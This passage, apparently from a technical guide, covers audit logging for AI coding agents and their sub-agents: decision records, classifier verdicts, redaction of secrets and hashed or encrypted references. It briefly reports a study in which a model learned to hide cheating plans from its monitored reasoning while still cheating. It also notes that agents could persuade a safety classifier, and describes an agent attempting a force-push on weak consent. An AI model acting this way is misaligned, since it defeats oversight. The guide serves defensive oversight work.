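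A company that needs this information can use a hook to make the decision in its own script. Claude Code then logs the source as `hook` and gives the script the call's `tool_use_id`. The script can write the rule and policy version to a separate log, and a reviewer can join the two logs on that identifier.

### Classifier verdicts

Cowork, an agent in Anthropic's desktop app, exports a similar `tool_decision` event. When its auto mode handles a call, the event can include a classifier verdict with one of four values, which Anthropic defines as follows:

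- `allow`: the classifier approved the call.
- `block`: the classifier blocked it, or the check failed partway through.
- `no_verdict`: the check ran but gave no usable answer, so Cowork denied the call.
- `unavailable`: the check couldn't run or finish, so Cowork denied the call.

All four come with the source `config`. The last two are refusals in which nothing judged the action unsafe, and a good decision record separates them from real blocks. Codex's Auto-review also reports timeouts separately, with a notice to the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action unsafe. The `block` value still covers both kinds of refusal, so a rise in blocks could mean a misbehaving agent or a partial outage.

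A classifier's decision is harder to check later than a rule's. Anyone with version 14 of the policy can apply it again to c-12's call and get the same answer, but a classifier's answer depends on its model, its instructions and the part of the conversation it was given. The record should therefore identify the classifier's version and settings. Anthropic's documented fields don't include them.

The record should also identify what the classifier treated as permission. In Anthropic's tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls, but let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. The second rate is rough because it represents only about nine actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to the action. For example, after a user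 said "Clean up the PR", the agent attempted a force-push, which overwrites a shared history. If an `allow` record included the number of the message that the classifier treated as consent, a reviewer could check for this error directly.

Sub-agents make the consent problem worse because the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's calls, and in a child's run the parent's instruction replaces the user's message. If p-7 told c-12 to read the database, the task would look fully authorized to the classifier checking c-12. Anthropic therefore also runs the classifier when the parent hands over the work and when the child returns its results. The classifier can refuse the handover, but it can only add a warning to the results. Ana's log needs a decision record for each of these checks, including the one on the call that started c-12. It also needs a third outcome, "allowed with a warning",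 in addition to accept and reject.

### Codex and Open Policy Agent

Codex logs permission checks in a separate event, `codex.tool_decision`. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, this event records whether Codex approved or denied the call and whether the decision came from configuration or from the user. An agent can now also review requests in the user's place. *Log automated reviewer approval sources distinctly* (gabec-openai, 2026), a change to Codex's code, gave that agent's approvals their own source, `automated_reviewer`. A count of human approvals that uses only the source field will therefore exclude the agent's approvals.

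Codex's network proxy, which allows or blocks connections, records more. mcgrew-oai (2026), an OpenAI developer, explains that each of its policy events has a scope, a decision, a source and a reason. An event can have the decision "allow" and the reason "not_allowed", which means that the baseline policy would have refused the connection but another decider overrode it. Because the event keeps both values, a reviewer can search for every exception to the baseline policy.

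Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a policy engine, a separate program that other software queries to check whether a request meets a company's rules. Its decision log is the most complete of the three on rules and versions. OPA's *Decision Logs* lists a unique identifier for each decision, the policy's path and its revision at the time, the input and the result. If the rule writers assigned identifiers, the log also lists the rules that OPA successfully evaluated. For Ana's refused read, an investigator could retrieve revision 14 and run the same query again.

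| | Claude Code | Codex | OPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | Six sources, plus a classifier verdict | Configuration, user or automated reviewer | Always the policy |
| Rule | Only for some classifier blocks, with detailed logging | Only a reason, on network events | Yes, if its author gave it an identifier |
| Policy version | No | No | Yes |
| Link from an approval to an earlier refusal | No | No | No |

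OPA's log is weaker at identifying people and agents. Its `requested_by` field identifies the client that sent the query, for example by network address, and for Ana's job that client would be the runtime. The run number c-12 and Ana's approval would appear only if the runtime included them in the input. OPA would log that input and return "true", but the entry would only be evidence of what the runtime reported, so dec-2 would still be needed to show that Ana approved anything. OPA also doesn't enforce its decisions, so the runtime needs its own record of whether it enforced them.

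An administrator can configure OPA to leave some decisions out of its log. One example in its documentation drops every allowed request to a certain rule, which saves space and keeps the refusals. With a similar rule for `db.read`, Ana's log would contain the refusal but no decision for the read that went ahead. OPA also discards entries above a rate limit if the administrator sets one, and an agent that retries a refused call hundreds of times could well reach that limit.

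### What a person's approval is worth

A recorded human approval may not mean that the person considered the action carefully, although most reviewers give more weight to a record that names a person than to one that names a rule. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do push back when a decision seems to warrant it.

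The same article describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers who worked in a prepared coding environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

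Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, and people may take more care with their own company's systems than in a study. Even so, a gap this large makes it unsafe to read "approved by u-88" as "u-88 considered the risk". The record proves that Ana gave permission, which is often what matters for responsibility. To help a reviewer judge how closely she looked, it could also include when the prompt appeared, when she answered, and how many prompts she had already answered in that session. An approval given half a second after the sixtieth prompt of a session is weak evidence of review. These details also reveal Ana's working habits, so a company should limit who can see them.

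The record should also identify what the approver saw. In the experiment, the testers approved text on a screen, and the researchers could change that text without changing the command behind it. A prompt that displays the model's description of a call has the same weakness. The runtime should build the prompt from the call's actual arguments and record which template it used.

### Should the record include the model's reason?

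A reviewer would want to see any reason c-12 wrote before it asked for the database, such as "I need the failed transactions to confirm the timeout". OpenAI (2026) argues that ordinary security logs mostly record what happened, such as a process starting or a file changing, and leave defenders to work out why the agent did it. OpenAI's security team gives its Codex logs, including users' prompts, to an AI agent that helps sort expected behaviour from honest mistakes and real threats. Anthropic points out that when an agent's actions look harmless but its reasoning reveals a bad intention, only someone reading the reasoning would catch it.

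The reason an agent logs for an action may not be the real one. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, trained a model on coding tasks and penalized it when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model learned to keep such plans out of its reasoning but often went on cheating. A reviewer who relied on the reasoning would have thought the model had improved more than it had. The result concerns one model under an unusual penalty, so it doesn't give an error rate for agents in general. But it suggests that a company that uses logged reasons to train or score its agents could teach them to write better reasons without acting any differently.

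Anthropic keeps the agent's own text from its classifier for a related reason: the agent could talk the classifier into approving an action. When Anthropic tried including the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on the company's set of dangerous actions. The test added both at once, so it doesn't show how much of the drop the agent's messages caused. In OpenAI's Auto-review, the reviewer does read the agent's visible messages and tool results, but not its hidden reasoning. The agent's text can also mislead a human reviewer, especially when a fluent explanation appears next to the word "allowed".

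The other objection is that free text can repeat secrets. The child has Ana's password in its prompt and a customer's email address in its results, and either could appear in its explanation of why it needs the database. Most of the credential-like strings in the coding sessions that Khan and K S searched got there this way. The rationale from Codex's reviewer has the same problem, because a model writes it after reading the conversation.

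Much of the explanation reviewers want can come from text written before the run. The `approval_required` code on dec-1 comes from a fixed list. A rule can also include a justification written in advance, as OpenAI's rules for Codex do. For example, the justification in a rule permitting certain read-only commands is that they are for inspecting code changes. The decision record needs only the rule's identifier and version for a reviewer to find that text. Even short codes can be sensitive, and Cowork by default withholds the name of the rule behind a classifier's block, such as `data_exfiltration`. In an audit log with restricted access, a name from a fixed list seems worth including, since it can't contain a password.

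The model's explanation is better left in the transcript, with its message number on the decision record. An investigator with permission to read the transcript can then find the explanation and check it against other evidence. For example, if c-12 wrote that it needed the failed transactions, the database's log can show whether it read only those or the whole customer table.

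## Leaving prompts, secrets and raw tool results out

The model's explanation is only one of many texts that could contain Ana's password or the customer's email address. Suppose the password is `blue-Tractor-41` and the address is `kim@example.com`. During the job, one or both could end up in any of these places:

| Place | How the value gets there |
|---|---|
| Parent's prompt | Ana pastes the password |
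| Call that starts the child | The parent copies the password into the task |
| Child's prompt | The task arrives as c-12's instructions |
| Tool arguments | c-12 puts the password in a database command and the address in the ticket |
| Tool results | A line in the payment logs contains the address, and the ticket service may send back the ticket's text |
| Error messages | A database client that can't connect may print the connection details, including the password |
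| Web addresses | c-12 looks the customer up on a page whose address ends in `?email=kim%40example.com` |
| File names | c-12 saves its notes as `kim@example.com.txt` |
| Child's summary | c-12 names the customer whose payment failed |

The password comes from Ana and is passed down to the child agent, while the email address comes from the payment logs and is passed up towards Ana. A filter that checks only users' prompts would therefore miss the address, and one that checks only tool results would miss most copies of the password.

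### Why delegation multiplies the copies

Each handover of the password adds two copies, one in the parent's call and one in the child's prompt. If p-7 gave the password to three children and each of them gave it to two more, the nine handovers would leave 1 + 2 × 9 = 19 copies before any agent had logged in to the database. An agent working alone would have left one. Summaries also add copies, because the parent's transcript repeats whatever the child wrote.

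The copies can also differ, which makes them harder to find. A model writes each child's task in its own words, so "the database password is blue-Tractor-41" might become "log in with blue-Tractor-41". A search rule that relies on the word "password" would find only the first. The email address inside the web address in the table has `%40` in place of the @, so a simple email pattern would miss it.

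Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Redacting Personal Data* that personal data in a prompt also reaches the model provider, application logs and traces, and that a company has to protect and eventually delete every copy. Ana's company could delete the parent agent's transcript and still have the password in the child's.

### A fixed list of fields, or a filter

A company can keep this content out of its audit log in two ways. In the first, the runtime writes only fields from a fixed list. The entry for the child's successful database read might contain:

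```
tool:            payments-db
operation:       read
resource_class:  customer_data
outcome:         success
input_bytes:     212
result_bytes:    48210
duration_ms:     340
```

None of these fields accepts text from a model or a tool, so the password can't get into the entry. The tool's name, the operation and the resource class come from a register that the company writes when it connects the tool. The outcome comes from a short list, and the rest are numbers.

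In the second design, the runtime logs everything and a filter replaces whatever looks like a secret or personal data with a placeholder. The entry keeps the database query and its result, but an email address in them appears as, for example, `[EMAIL_1]`. A reviewer can see what the child asked for, which the fixed list doesn't show.

When a new field appears, a fixed list of fields to keep omits it, so the company may lose evidence, while a filter lets it through unless it recognises the contents, so the company may expose data. For example, from version 2.1.287, Claude Code's prompt events carry the prompt's text under `prompt_text` as well as the old name, `prompt`. Anthropic therefore tells companies that remove prompts by field name to list both. A company that missed this advice would go on storing prompts it thought it had removed, but one that kept only listed fields wouldn't have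 had to change anything.

Claude Code uses a fixed list for at least one kind of data, the settings that administrators impose on developers' machines. If a company chooses to export them, Claude Code leaves out any setting that its schema doesn't declare. It exports true-or-false values, most numbers and choices from a fixed set, and replaces every other string with "[REDACTED]". A rule against reading a certain file appears as `Read([REDACTED])`, so a reviewer can see that the rule exists but not which file it protects. Claude Code still exports the names of environment variables, which are free text and could include a customer's name.

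The French AI company Mistral offers something close to both designs. Its *Data redaction* describes a default mode that scans text for patterns such as API tokens, email addresses, card-like numbers and IPv4 addresses. Ana's password resembles none of these, and Mistral warns that the default is "a safety net, not a guarantee". A strict mode blanks all structured values and any value under a sensitive field name, then scans what is left. This removes most prompts and responses, but it falls short of a fixed list because a plain string under a field name that Mistral doesn't treat as sensitive still goes out if the scan finds nothing.

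The filter's location also matters. Mistral's filter runs on the machine that produces the data, before export. Yashwant and colleagues put theirs earlier, in front of the model, so that the provider, the logs and the traces all receive the same placeholders. This would work for the customer's address, which the child probably doesn't need to diagnose a payment fault. But the child needs the password to log in, so other software would have to put the real value back just before login.

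It would be simpler for the runtime to hold the password and attach it to the database call, as it does with Ana's token for the ticket service. The password would then not appear in any prompt. The runtime would also have the exact string and could search every outgoing entry for it, which is much more reliable than guessing what a password looks like. The search would miss an encoded copy unless it also looked for the encoded form.

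According to OpenAI, Codex can also withhold environment variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names from the commands it runs, so those commands can't print them into the logs. A database password in a variable called `DATABASE_URL` would still reach the commands.

### How much do detectors miss?

The filter design depends on how well its detector finds sensitive content. Ana's password is harder to detect than the customer's address because passwords have no standard format.

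*Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine scanners on 194 real credentials in the JavaScript code of 113 web applications at one organisation. The best scanner, SecretSifter, found 151 and the next best, TruffleHog, found 71. Gorijala, the paper's first author, wrote SecretSifter, but the researchers tried to help four of its competitors by adding six rules for the most common kinds of credential in the test set. On a subset of 129 credentials, these rules raised TruffleHog's success rate from 7.0% to 49.6%. A scanner's performance thus depends heavily on whether it has rules for the credentials a company uses.

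Only three of the 194 were ordinary user passwords, so the results give little idea of how well the scanners would detect `blue-Tractor-41`. Compressed web code is also quite different from an agent's log.

Email addresses are easier to detect. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) compared detectors on 100 tidy synthetic texts and 560 messy ones, with run-on sentences, typing errors, abbreviations and mixed languages. Presidio, Microsoft's open-source detector, found every email address in the tidy texts and 95.2% in the messy ones. Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, found 100% and 93.8%. These figures somewhat overstate how well the detectors would work for redaction, because the study counted partial matches as successes, and these can leave part of an address visible.

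A miss rate of 4.8% matters more when there are many copies of the same value. If `kim@example.com` appeared in six places and the detector's misses were independent, the chance that it missed at least one copy would be 1 − 0.952⁶, or about 26%. The detector will often catch or miss copies in similar text together, so the real figure is probably between 5% and 26%.

Names are even harder to filter out. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) found 159 names that Presidio had missed in real tutoring transcripts. Yashwant and colleagues tested four filters on 100 synthetic resumes. Pattern matching caught 800 of 900 personal details, and all 100 misses were referees' names that the system didn't already have.

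When the researchers added a language-analysis component that recognises names, the filter caught all 900. It took 13 milliseconds for a typical resume, against about nine seconds for a typical model call, so speed is a poor reason to rely on patterns alone. The perfect score may not carry over to Ana's logs, because the resumes all had the same layout and the researchers drew the names of the 100 referees from a list of only five.

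The weakest results come from *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), which tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. Presidio found 7% of the most sensitive details, such as religion, medical information and dates of birth, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. A language model therefore looks like the better filter for this kind of data, but sending it the text creates another copy. It can also return unusable output, as Qwen did for 2.5% of the messy texts in Zafar and Nowaczyk's test. When that happens, a logging system should withhold the entry rather than write it unfiltered.

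| Test | Detector | Missed | Share of flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Secrets That Survive Everything*: 194 credentials in web code | SecretSifter | 22% | 14% |
| Same | TruffleHog, with added rules | 63% | 10% |
| Same | SecretFinder, with added rules | 68% | 96% |
| Zafar and Nowaczyk: email addresses in messy text | Presidio | 4.8% | 26%, over all types of data |
| Same | Qwen2.5-3B | 6.2% | 8%, over all types of data |
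| Vats and colleagues: most sensitive details, 25 languages | Presidio | 93% | No figure for this group |
| Same | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | No figure for this group |

A false alarm can delete evidence from an audit log. SecretFinder flagged 1,402 strings that weren't credentials, largely because its patterns for long identifiers also matched harmless ones such as build fingerprints. One of the added rules looks for keys of 32 hexadecimal characters, which is also the format of an OpenTelemetry trace identifier. A filter with that rule could remove the field that links the refused database read to c-12.

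Dates cause similar trouble. *SurrogateShield* (2026), which compares a new detector with Presidio, reports that only about half of Presidio's flags for dates of birth were right, because its recogniser responds to any date. In an audit log, Presidio could therefore blank the timestamps. Unchecked pattern matches for secrets can be even less reliable. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a collection of 97,479 strings from public code that matched patterns for secrets, of which only 15,084 were real secrets.

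### What the products record by default

Claude Code has five switches for content, and all are off unless someone sets them.

| Setting | What it adds | What it could copy from Ana's job |
|---|---|---|
| `OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS` | Prompts | The password |
| `OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES` | The model's replies | The address, from the child's summary |
| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS` | Commands, file paths, web addresses, other arguments, error messages and the real names of tools | The password in the database command and the address in the ticket |
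| `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT` | File contents, command output and results from MCP tools, in traces | The log line with the address |
| `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES` | The whole conversation, with every model call | Both, many times |

If an administrator turns on the export of prompts and leaves the switch for replies unset, Claude Code exports replies as well. Length limits give little protection. With tool details on, Claude Code shortens individual arguments of more than 512 characters, but it exports shell commands in full, and these can include database passwords.

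With every switch off, Claude Code still records the lengths of prompts and replies, and error categories. If a file is missing, for example, it records `Error:ENOENT` but not the file's name. A repository's settings can't turn content capture on, so Ana wouldn't start exporting prompts just by opening someone else's project.

Metadata-only logs can still contain personal details. Cowork always exports the paths of folders a user connects to a task, so a folder named after a customer would put that name in the log. In deployments that use Anthropic accounts, it also sends the user's email address. Anthropic warns that some older versions sent prompts, replies and tool details if nobody had configured the content setting. To ensure a device sends only metadata, an administrator has to give the content setting an empty list, `[]`; Cowork treats an empty string as no setting.

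Codex exports nothing until someone configures it, and then it leaves out prompts unless `log_user_prompt` is on. But its `tool_result` event includes a snippet of the tool's output. owenlin0 (2026) also lists raw tool arguments among that event's contents in *feat(otel): safe tracing*, a change to Codex's code. With `log_user_prompt` off, the log would omit Ana's prompt, but the password she typed in it could still enter the log through the child agent's database command.

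OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, has the opposite default. In the issue report *Security*, OpenSourceSoul objects that its traces include model output and the inputs and outputs of tools unless a developer turns off `trace_include_sensitive_data`. Turning it off may not be enough for sub-agents. In *trace_include_sensitive_data=False does not apply to agents as tools*, panilya reported that the traces still showed the system prompt, input and output of an agent that another agent had called as a tool. If Ana's application had this fault, its traces could omit the parent agent's text but include the sub-agent's, along with the password it contains.

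Turning off one log may leave another running. A user in the forum thread *Sensitive data in logs* disabled tracing and the SDK's logging of model and tool data but still found that data in the logs on OpenAI's dashboard. The SDK's settings probably control only what the SDK writes, while the dashboard shows requests that reached OpenAI's servers.

OpenTelemetry restricts content capture more than several of the tools that use its format do. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* says that software should not capture instructions, user messages or model outputs by default, but should let users opt in. Tool arguments and results are also opt-in. For users who want this content, the document recommends storing it separately in production and putting only a reference in the trace, an approach the next section covers.

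"Should not" leaves room for exceptions. *OpenTelemetry OpenAI Agents instrumentation*, the documentation for an add-on to OpenAI's toolkit, says the add-on records prompts and completions by default. The monitoring company Sentry says in *Data Privacy* that its agent integrations also collect prompts, tool arguments and tool results unless someone turns this off. Ana's company therefore can't assume that a tool with "OpenTelemetry" in its name leaves content out.

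### When the tool's name counts as content

Strict defaults have a cost. As with the refused database read, Claude Code by default gives the name of any tool on a company's own MCP server as `mcp_tool`. If the payment database and the issue tracker both had such servers, the main details of c-12's two successful calls would be:

```
tool_name: mcp_tool   success: true   input: 212 bytes   result: 48210 bytes
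tool_name: mcp_tool   success: true   input: 640 bytes   result: 95 bytes
```

A reviewer might guess from the sizes that the first call read data and the second wrote some, but nothing in the entries identifies the payment database.

Anthropic presumably hides these server names because users choose them, and a name like `acme-takeover` would itself reveal a secret. Claude Code does keep the names that Anthropic gave to the servers built into its desktop app. According to the documentation, without them nobody could tell which tool a rejected call was for. Ana's company has the same problem with its own database.

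To get the real names, the company has to turn on `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`, which also adds commands, arguments and error messages. It could then strip these out at its collector, the server that receives the telemetry. The safest rule would keep a short list of fields, including the server and tool names on MCP calls, and drop everything else. But the password would still reach the collector, and it would be stored if the rule had a fault.

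A hook script, like the one that logs the rule behind a decision, avoids this by looking up the tool in a register and writing only an approved name, such as `payments-db`. If the tool isn't in the register, the script can write "unregistered tool", which is a useful warning.

### Logs that exposed prompts and keys

In January 2025 researchers at Wiz, a security company, found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could query without a password. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including users' chat messages and secret keys. Missing access control exposed the database, but the contents of the logs made the exposure much more serious. If the logs had held only fields like the seven above, an intruder would have learned which tools ran and when, but not obtained any conversations or keys.

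Data can also leak between two logs in the same product. Before March 2026, turning on trace export in Codex could send prompts and tool data to the tracing system. OpenAI deliberately kept detailed content in its internal security logs, and wanted traces only to find out what was slow. But the library Codex used had a single interface for both, so the trace exporter could pick up events meant for the security logs. owenlin0 describes this as a way for sensitive data to reach traces by accident, and doesn't report any misuse.

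The fix limited traces to summaries such as durations, counts, sizes and status, and kept prompts, arguments and outputs in the security log. It also removed the `tool_decision` events from the traces, so a company that collected only Codex's traces would lose its record of which calls a person or rule had approved.

Sensitive data can be hard to remove once it has been logged. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Urgent Need for Ability to DELETE Agent SDK Traces from Org Data* had found no way to delete sensitive data that a trace had recorded by mistake, through either the website or the API. Ana can change her password if a log exposes it, but the customer is unlikely to change an email address for that reason.

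### Which fields to keep

Many details that are too sensitive to record in full are still useful as categories. The path `/srv/payments/logs/kim@example.com.txt` can become "payment logs", and a database client's long error message can become "login failed". The categories should come from the company's register, because a model that wrote its own could include the email address.

A category based on the source can be wrong about the contents. The register may describe the payment logs as technical data even though one line contains a customer's email address. To help with this, the runtime can scan the result with a detector, write "email address found" in the entry and discard the text. If the detector misses the address, the entry has the wrong label but doesn't reveal the address.

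The size of a tool result can also reveal its content. If a sub-agent asks whether a certain customer has an account, the reply may be a few bytes longer for "no account found" than for "yes", so a reader of the log could work out the answer from the exact size. For lookups like this, the company can record a size range instead. For most calls the exact size is worth keeping, because it helps a reviewer distinguish a read of a few failed payments from a copy of the whole customer table.

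| Field | Treatment | In Ana's log |
|---|---|---|
| Time, call, run and parent run | Always record | call-44, c-12, p-7 |
| Principal | Always record | Account u-88, not Ana's email address |
| Delegation, scope identifier and policy version | Always record | d-2, s-3, version 14 |
| Decision, decider and reason code | Always record | Refused by the rule `child-db-read`: `approval_required` |
| Tool and operation, from the company's register | Always record | `payments-db`, read |
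| Outcome, duration and sizes | Always record | For the approved read: success, 340 ms, 48,210 bytes |
| File path or database table | Record as a category | "Payment logs" or "customer data" |
| Web address | Record as a category | "Issue tracker, outside company" |
| Shell command | Record as a category | "Database client" |
| Error message | Record as a category | "Login failed" |
| Personal data in a result | Record as a category | "Email address found" |
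| Passwords, keys and tokens | Never record | `blue-Tractor-41` |
| Prompts and tasks | Never record | Ana's request and the parent's instructions to c-12 |
| Text of tool arguments | Never record | The database query and the ticket's description |
| Raw tool results | Never record | The log line with `kim@example.com` |
| The model's replies and explanations | Never record | c-12's summary and its reason for wanting the database |

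## Pointing to withheld content with hashes and restricted copies

Leaving text out of the log makes it hard for Ana's company to prove later what the text was. Suppose the customer complains that their email address is in the ticket, and Ana's manager asks whether the parent agent, p-7, told the child, c-12, to include customer details. An engineer finds a file on Ana's laptop that seems to contain p-7's instructions. The log shows that p-7 started c-12, but it doesn't show whether the file holds the original instructions or an edited version.

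A *hash* can settle this. A hash function turns text of any length into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common one, gives 64 hexadecimal characters. The same text always produces the same fingerprint, a one-letter change produces a completely different one, and nobody has published a practical way to find two texts that share one. The check works like this:

1. When p-7 starts c-12, the runtime computes the hash of the instructions and writes it in the spawn record.
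2. Later, an investigator computes the hash of the text in the file.
3. If the two match, the file contains the text that the runtime hashed. If they differ, someone changed the text or saved it in another form.

Even an extra line break changes the hash, so the company needs a fixed rule for preparing the text. According to Anthropic, Claude Code writes the settings that administrators impose on it as JSON with sorted keys and no spaces before hashing them, so two machines with the same policy produce the same hash. The runtime should also hash a text before shortening it. Claude Code cuts captured content at 60 KB by default, and a hash of the shortened text wouldn't match the full file.

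### Recovering short values by guessing

Nobody can practically run SHA-256 backwards, but anyone can hash guesses and compare the results with the log. The time to try every possible value is the number of values divided by the number of guesses per second. At a billion guesses a second, which a good graphics card can exceed, the times are:

| Hashed value | Possible values | Time to try them all |
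|---|---|---|
| Six-digit code | 10⁶ | 1 millisecond |
| Email address from a list of 5 million customers | 5 × 10⁶ | 5 milliseconds |
| Password built like `blue-Tractor-41` | 20 colours × 50,000 words × 100 numbers = 10⁸ | 0.1 seconds |
| Nine-digit number | 10⁹ | 1 second |
| 128-bit random key | 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years |

Length gives no protection if the attacker knows most of the text. Suppose c-12 logs in to the database with a standard 200-character command in which only the password varies. The attacker still has only 10⁸ possibilities to try.

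Claude Code sends the settings digest only if someone opts in, because a reader could recover a short policy by hashing guesses and comparing them with the digest. The same opt-in also sends a redacted copy of the settings, but the digest is a hash of the unredacted version. If the copy shows a single rule, `Read([REDACTED])`, the reader has only one file path to guess.

Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes an open-source package for logging agents' actions. The package similarly stores hashed values with a redacted summary instead of raw arguments. The article mentions no salt or key for these hashes. Without one, someone could use the summary to narrow down guesses at the original values, just as they could with the redacted settings.

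### Adding a random salt

A *salt* is a random number that the runtime adds to the text before hashing it:

```
fingerprint = SHA-256(salt + text)
```

If each record has its own 128-bit salt, two records of the same password have different fingerprints. But if the salt is in the log beside the fingerprint, an attacker can add it to each guess and still find Ana's password in a tenth of a second. The company therefore has to keep the salt out of the log. An attacker then has to guess the salt as well, which takes the 10²² years shown in the table.

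This method suits a dispute with an outsider. To prove what p-7 told c-12 without exposing any other record, the company discloses that one text and its salt, and the outsider repeats the calculation.

Salts make searching harder, though. An investigator who wants to know where `blue-Tractor-41` went can't compute one fingerprint and search for it, because every record would have a different fingerprint. They would need the salt of every record they wanted to test.

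### Testing a suspected value in Vault's audit log

A keyed hash, such as the HMAC used in macaroons, makes that search possible. Hashing many records' values with the same secret key gives equal values equal fingerprints, but nobody without the key can test guesses about those values.

HashiCorp's Vault stores passwords and keys and supplies them to other software. According to HashiCorp's *Audit logging*, Vault's audit log covers almost all requests and responses, and by default Vault replaces most strings in the log with a keyed hash (HMAC-SHA256). It doesn't hash numbers or true-or-false values, so a nine-digit account number sent as a number would appear in full. HashiCorp advises customers to send sensitive numbers as strings. Vault also leaves the request headers it records unhashed unless an administrator changes this.

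An operator can test whether a known value was logged. HashiCorp's */sys/audit-hash* describes an interface that takes a string and returns its hash, computed with the log's key. The operator then searches the log for that hash, without handling the key.

Vault's own log wouldn't settle whether Ana's password reached c-12, because it covers requests to Vault and she pasted the password into a prompt. Her company could build the same mechanism into the agent runtime. A fingerprint of each whole prompt wouldn't help, since the password is only part of the text, so the runtime would have to fingerprint smaller pieces. It could, for example, take every unbroken string of at least eight characters that includes a digit, strip punctuation from the ends and compute a keyed hash. The entries for `blue-Tractor-41` might then be:

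```
time      run   text                     key   fingerprint
14:31:10  p-7   Ana's prompt             k-7   9c41...
14:33:02  p-7   call-31, start child     k-7   9c41...
14:33:03  c-12  opening prompt           k-7   9c41...
14:36:05  c-12  call-44, database read   k-7   9c41...
15:39:00  c-12  call-52, database read   k-7   9c41...
```

An investigator who submits the password gets back `9c41...` and finds these five entries. They show that p-7 passed the password to the child in call-31, and that the child put it in both database calls. The call that created the ticket has no matching fingerprint. This suggests that the password didn't go into the ticket but doesn't prove it, because an encoded copy such as `blue%2DTractor%2D41` would have a different fingerprint.

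### Limits of keyed hashes

Equal values have the same fingerprint under the same key, so even readers without the key can link them. If the fingerprint of `kim@example.com` appears on 40 tickets, a reader who identifies the customer on one ticket knows who is on the other 39. Claude Code uses this linkability on purpose in its `plugin_id_hash` field, which lets a company count the different third-party plugins on its machines without recording their names. A company can limit the linking by using a separate key for each kind of field or each job, but investigators then can't match values fingerprinted with different keys.

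Anyone with the key can also guess values at full speed. People who can only submit test values must guess more slowly, but they may still find the value. At 1,000 tests a second, they could try every six-digit code in 17 minutes and all 10⁸ passwords of Ana's type in 28 hours. A limit of ten tests a minute would extend the password search to 19 years.

The company should log each test too. Vault's testing interface isn't on HashiCorp's list of exempt endpoints, so tests should appear in the audit log with the fingerprint of the submitted value. An investigator who repeats a search should therefore expect earlier tests among the matches.

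After a key change, new fingerprints can't be compared with old ones. In Vault, when an administrator disables an audit device (a destination for log entries), the existing entries remain, but nobody can compute fingerprints to compare with them. Enabling the device again creates a new key, even at the same location. If Ana's company changes keys every month, it has to store a key identifier with each fingerprint, like `k-7` above, and keep old keys for as long as it wants to test old entries. An investigator who doesn't know when a password leaked has to compute its fingerprint with each month's key.

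For credentials that a system issues, the log can often use an identifier instead of a hash. Each Vault token has an *accessor*, which identifies the token and lets an administrator revoke it but gives no access to Vault. HashiCorp's *Best practices* therefore recommends leaving accessors unhashed. If the child had used a token like this for the database, a responder could have revoked it using the identifier in the log entry, but the password Ana pasted has no such identifier.

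### Keeping an encrypted copy elsewhere

A fingerprint can only confirm a text that someone still has. If the transcripts are gone, the company can't answer the manager's question about p-7's instructions unless it kept another copy. That copy can go in a separate store, as OpenTelemetry's conventions recommend.

Claude Code has a basic form of this. When set to log full model requests and responses, it can write them to files and record each file's path in the log event. Anthropic suggests collecting these files separately from the telemetry. But the event includes only the path and the content's length, with no hash, so an edit that kept the length the same would not show in the event. The files are also ordinary JSON, so a company using Claude Code would have to encrypt them itself.

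For the query that c-12 sends to the database in call-52, a fuller version could work like this:

1. The runtime replaces any secrets it knows with placeholders, so that the store doesn't become one more place with Ana's password in it.
2. It generates a random salt and computes the salted hash of the resulting text.
3. It generates a random encryption key, ck-881, and encrypts the text and the salt together.
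4. It sends the encrypted copy to a content store and the key to a separate key service.
5. It adds the references to the audit record.

```
call:          call-52
content_ref:   content-881
content_hash:  sha256:5b0e...
content_key:   ck-881
delete_after:  2027-01-02
```

To read the query, an investigator requests key ck-881 from the key service. The service can require a second person's approval, and it logs the request. The investigator then decrypts the copy and checks it against `content_hash`. People who use the audit log every day don't need access to the content, and the store's administrators can't read it without the key service.

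The hash has to cover the text with placeholders, not the original. If it covered the original, an investigator would have the salt and every word of the query except the password, and could find the password by guessing until the hash matched.

The runtime can also encrypt a copy for a named auditor with the auditor's public key, which can be shared freely. Only the auditor's private key can decrypt the copy, so even the company's administrators can't read it. If the private key is lost, nobody can read the copy, so a key held by the audit team, with a protected backup, is safer than one held by a single employee.

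| Method | Can someone with only the log guess a short value? | Can an investigator search for a suspected value? | What does an outside auditor need for a check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hash | Yes | Yes | The text |
| Salted hash, with the salt outside the log | No | Only with every record's salt | The text and its salt |
| Keyed hash | No | Yes, with help from whoever holds the key | The text, and either the key or the key holder's help |
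| Encrypted copy with a salted hash | No | Only by decrypting the copies | The encrypted copy and its key |

### What a record reveals without its content

Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend several of these methods in the privacy section of their internet draft. In their architecture, a company may register its records with an outside transparency service, where more people may see them than took part in the conversation. They therefore want formats to permit a *detached payload*, where the registered record contains only a hash of the conversation and the content stays elsewhere under the company's control. Records should also be able to refer to tool results by hash. If a record has to include the result itself, the format should allow it to be encrypted for a specific auditor.

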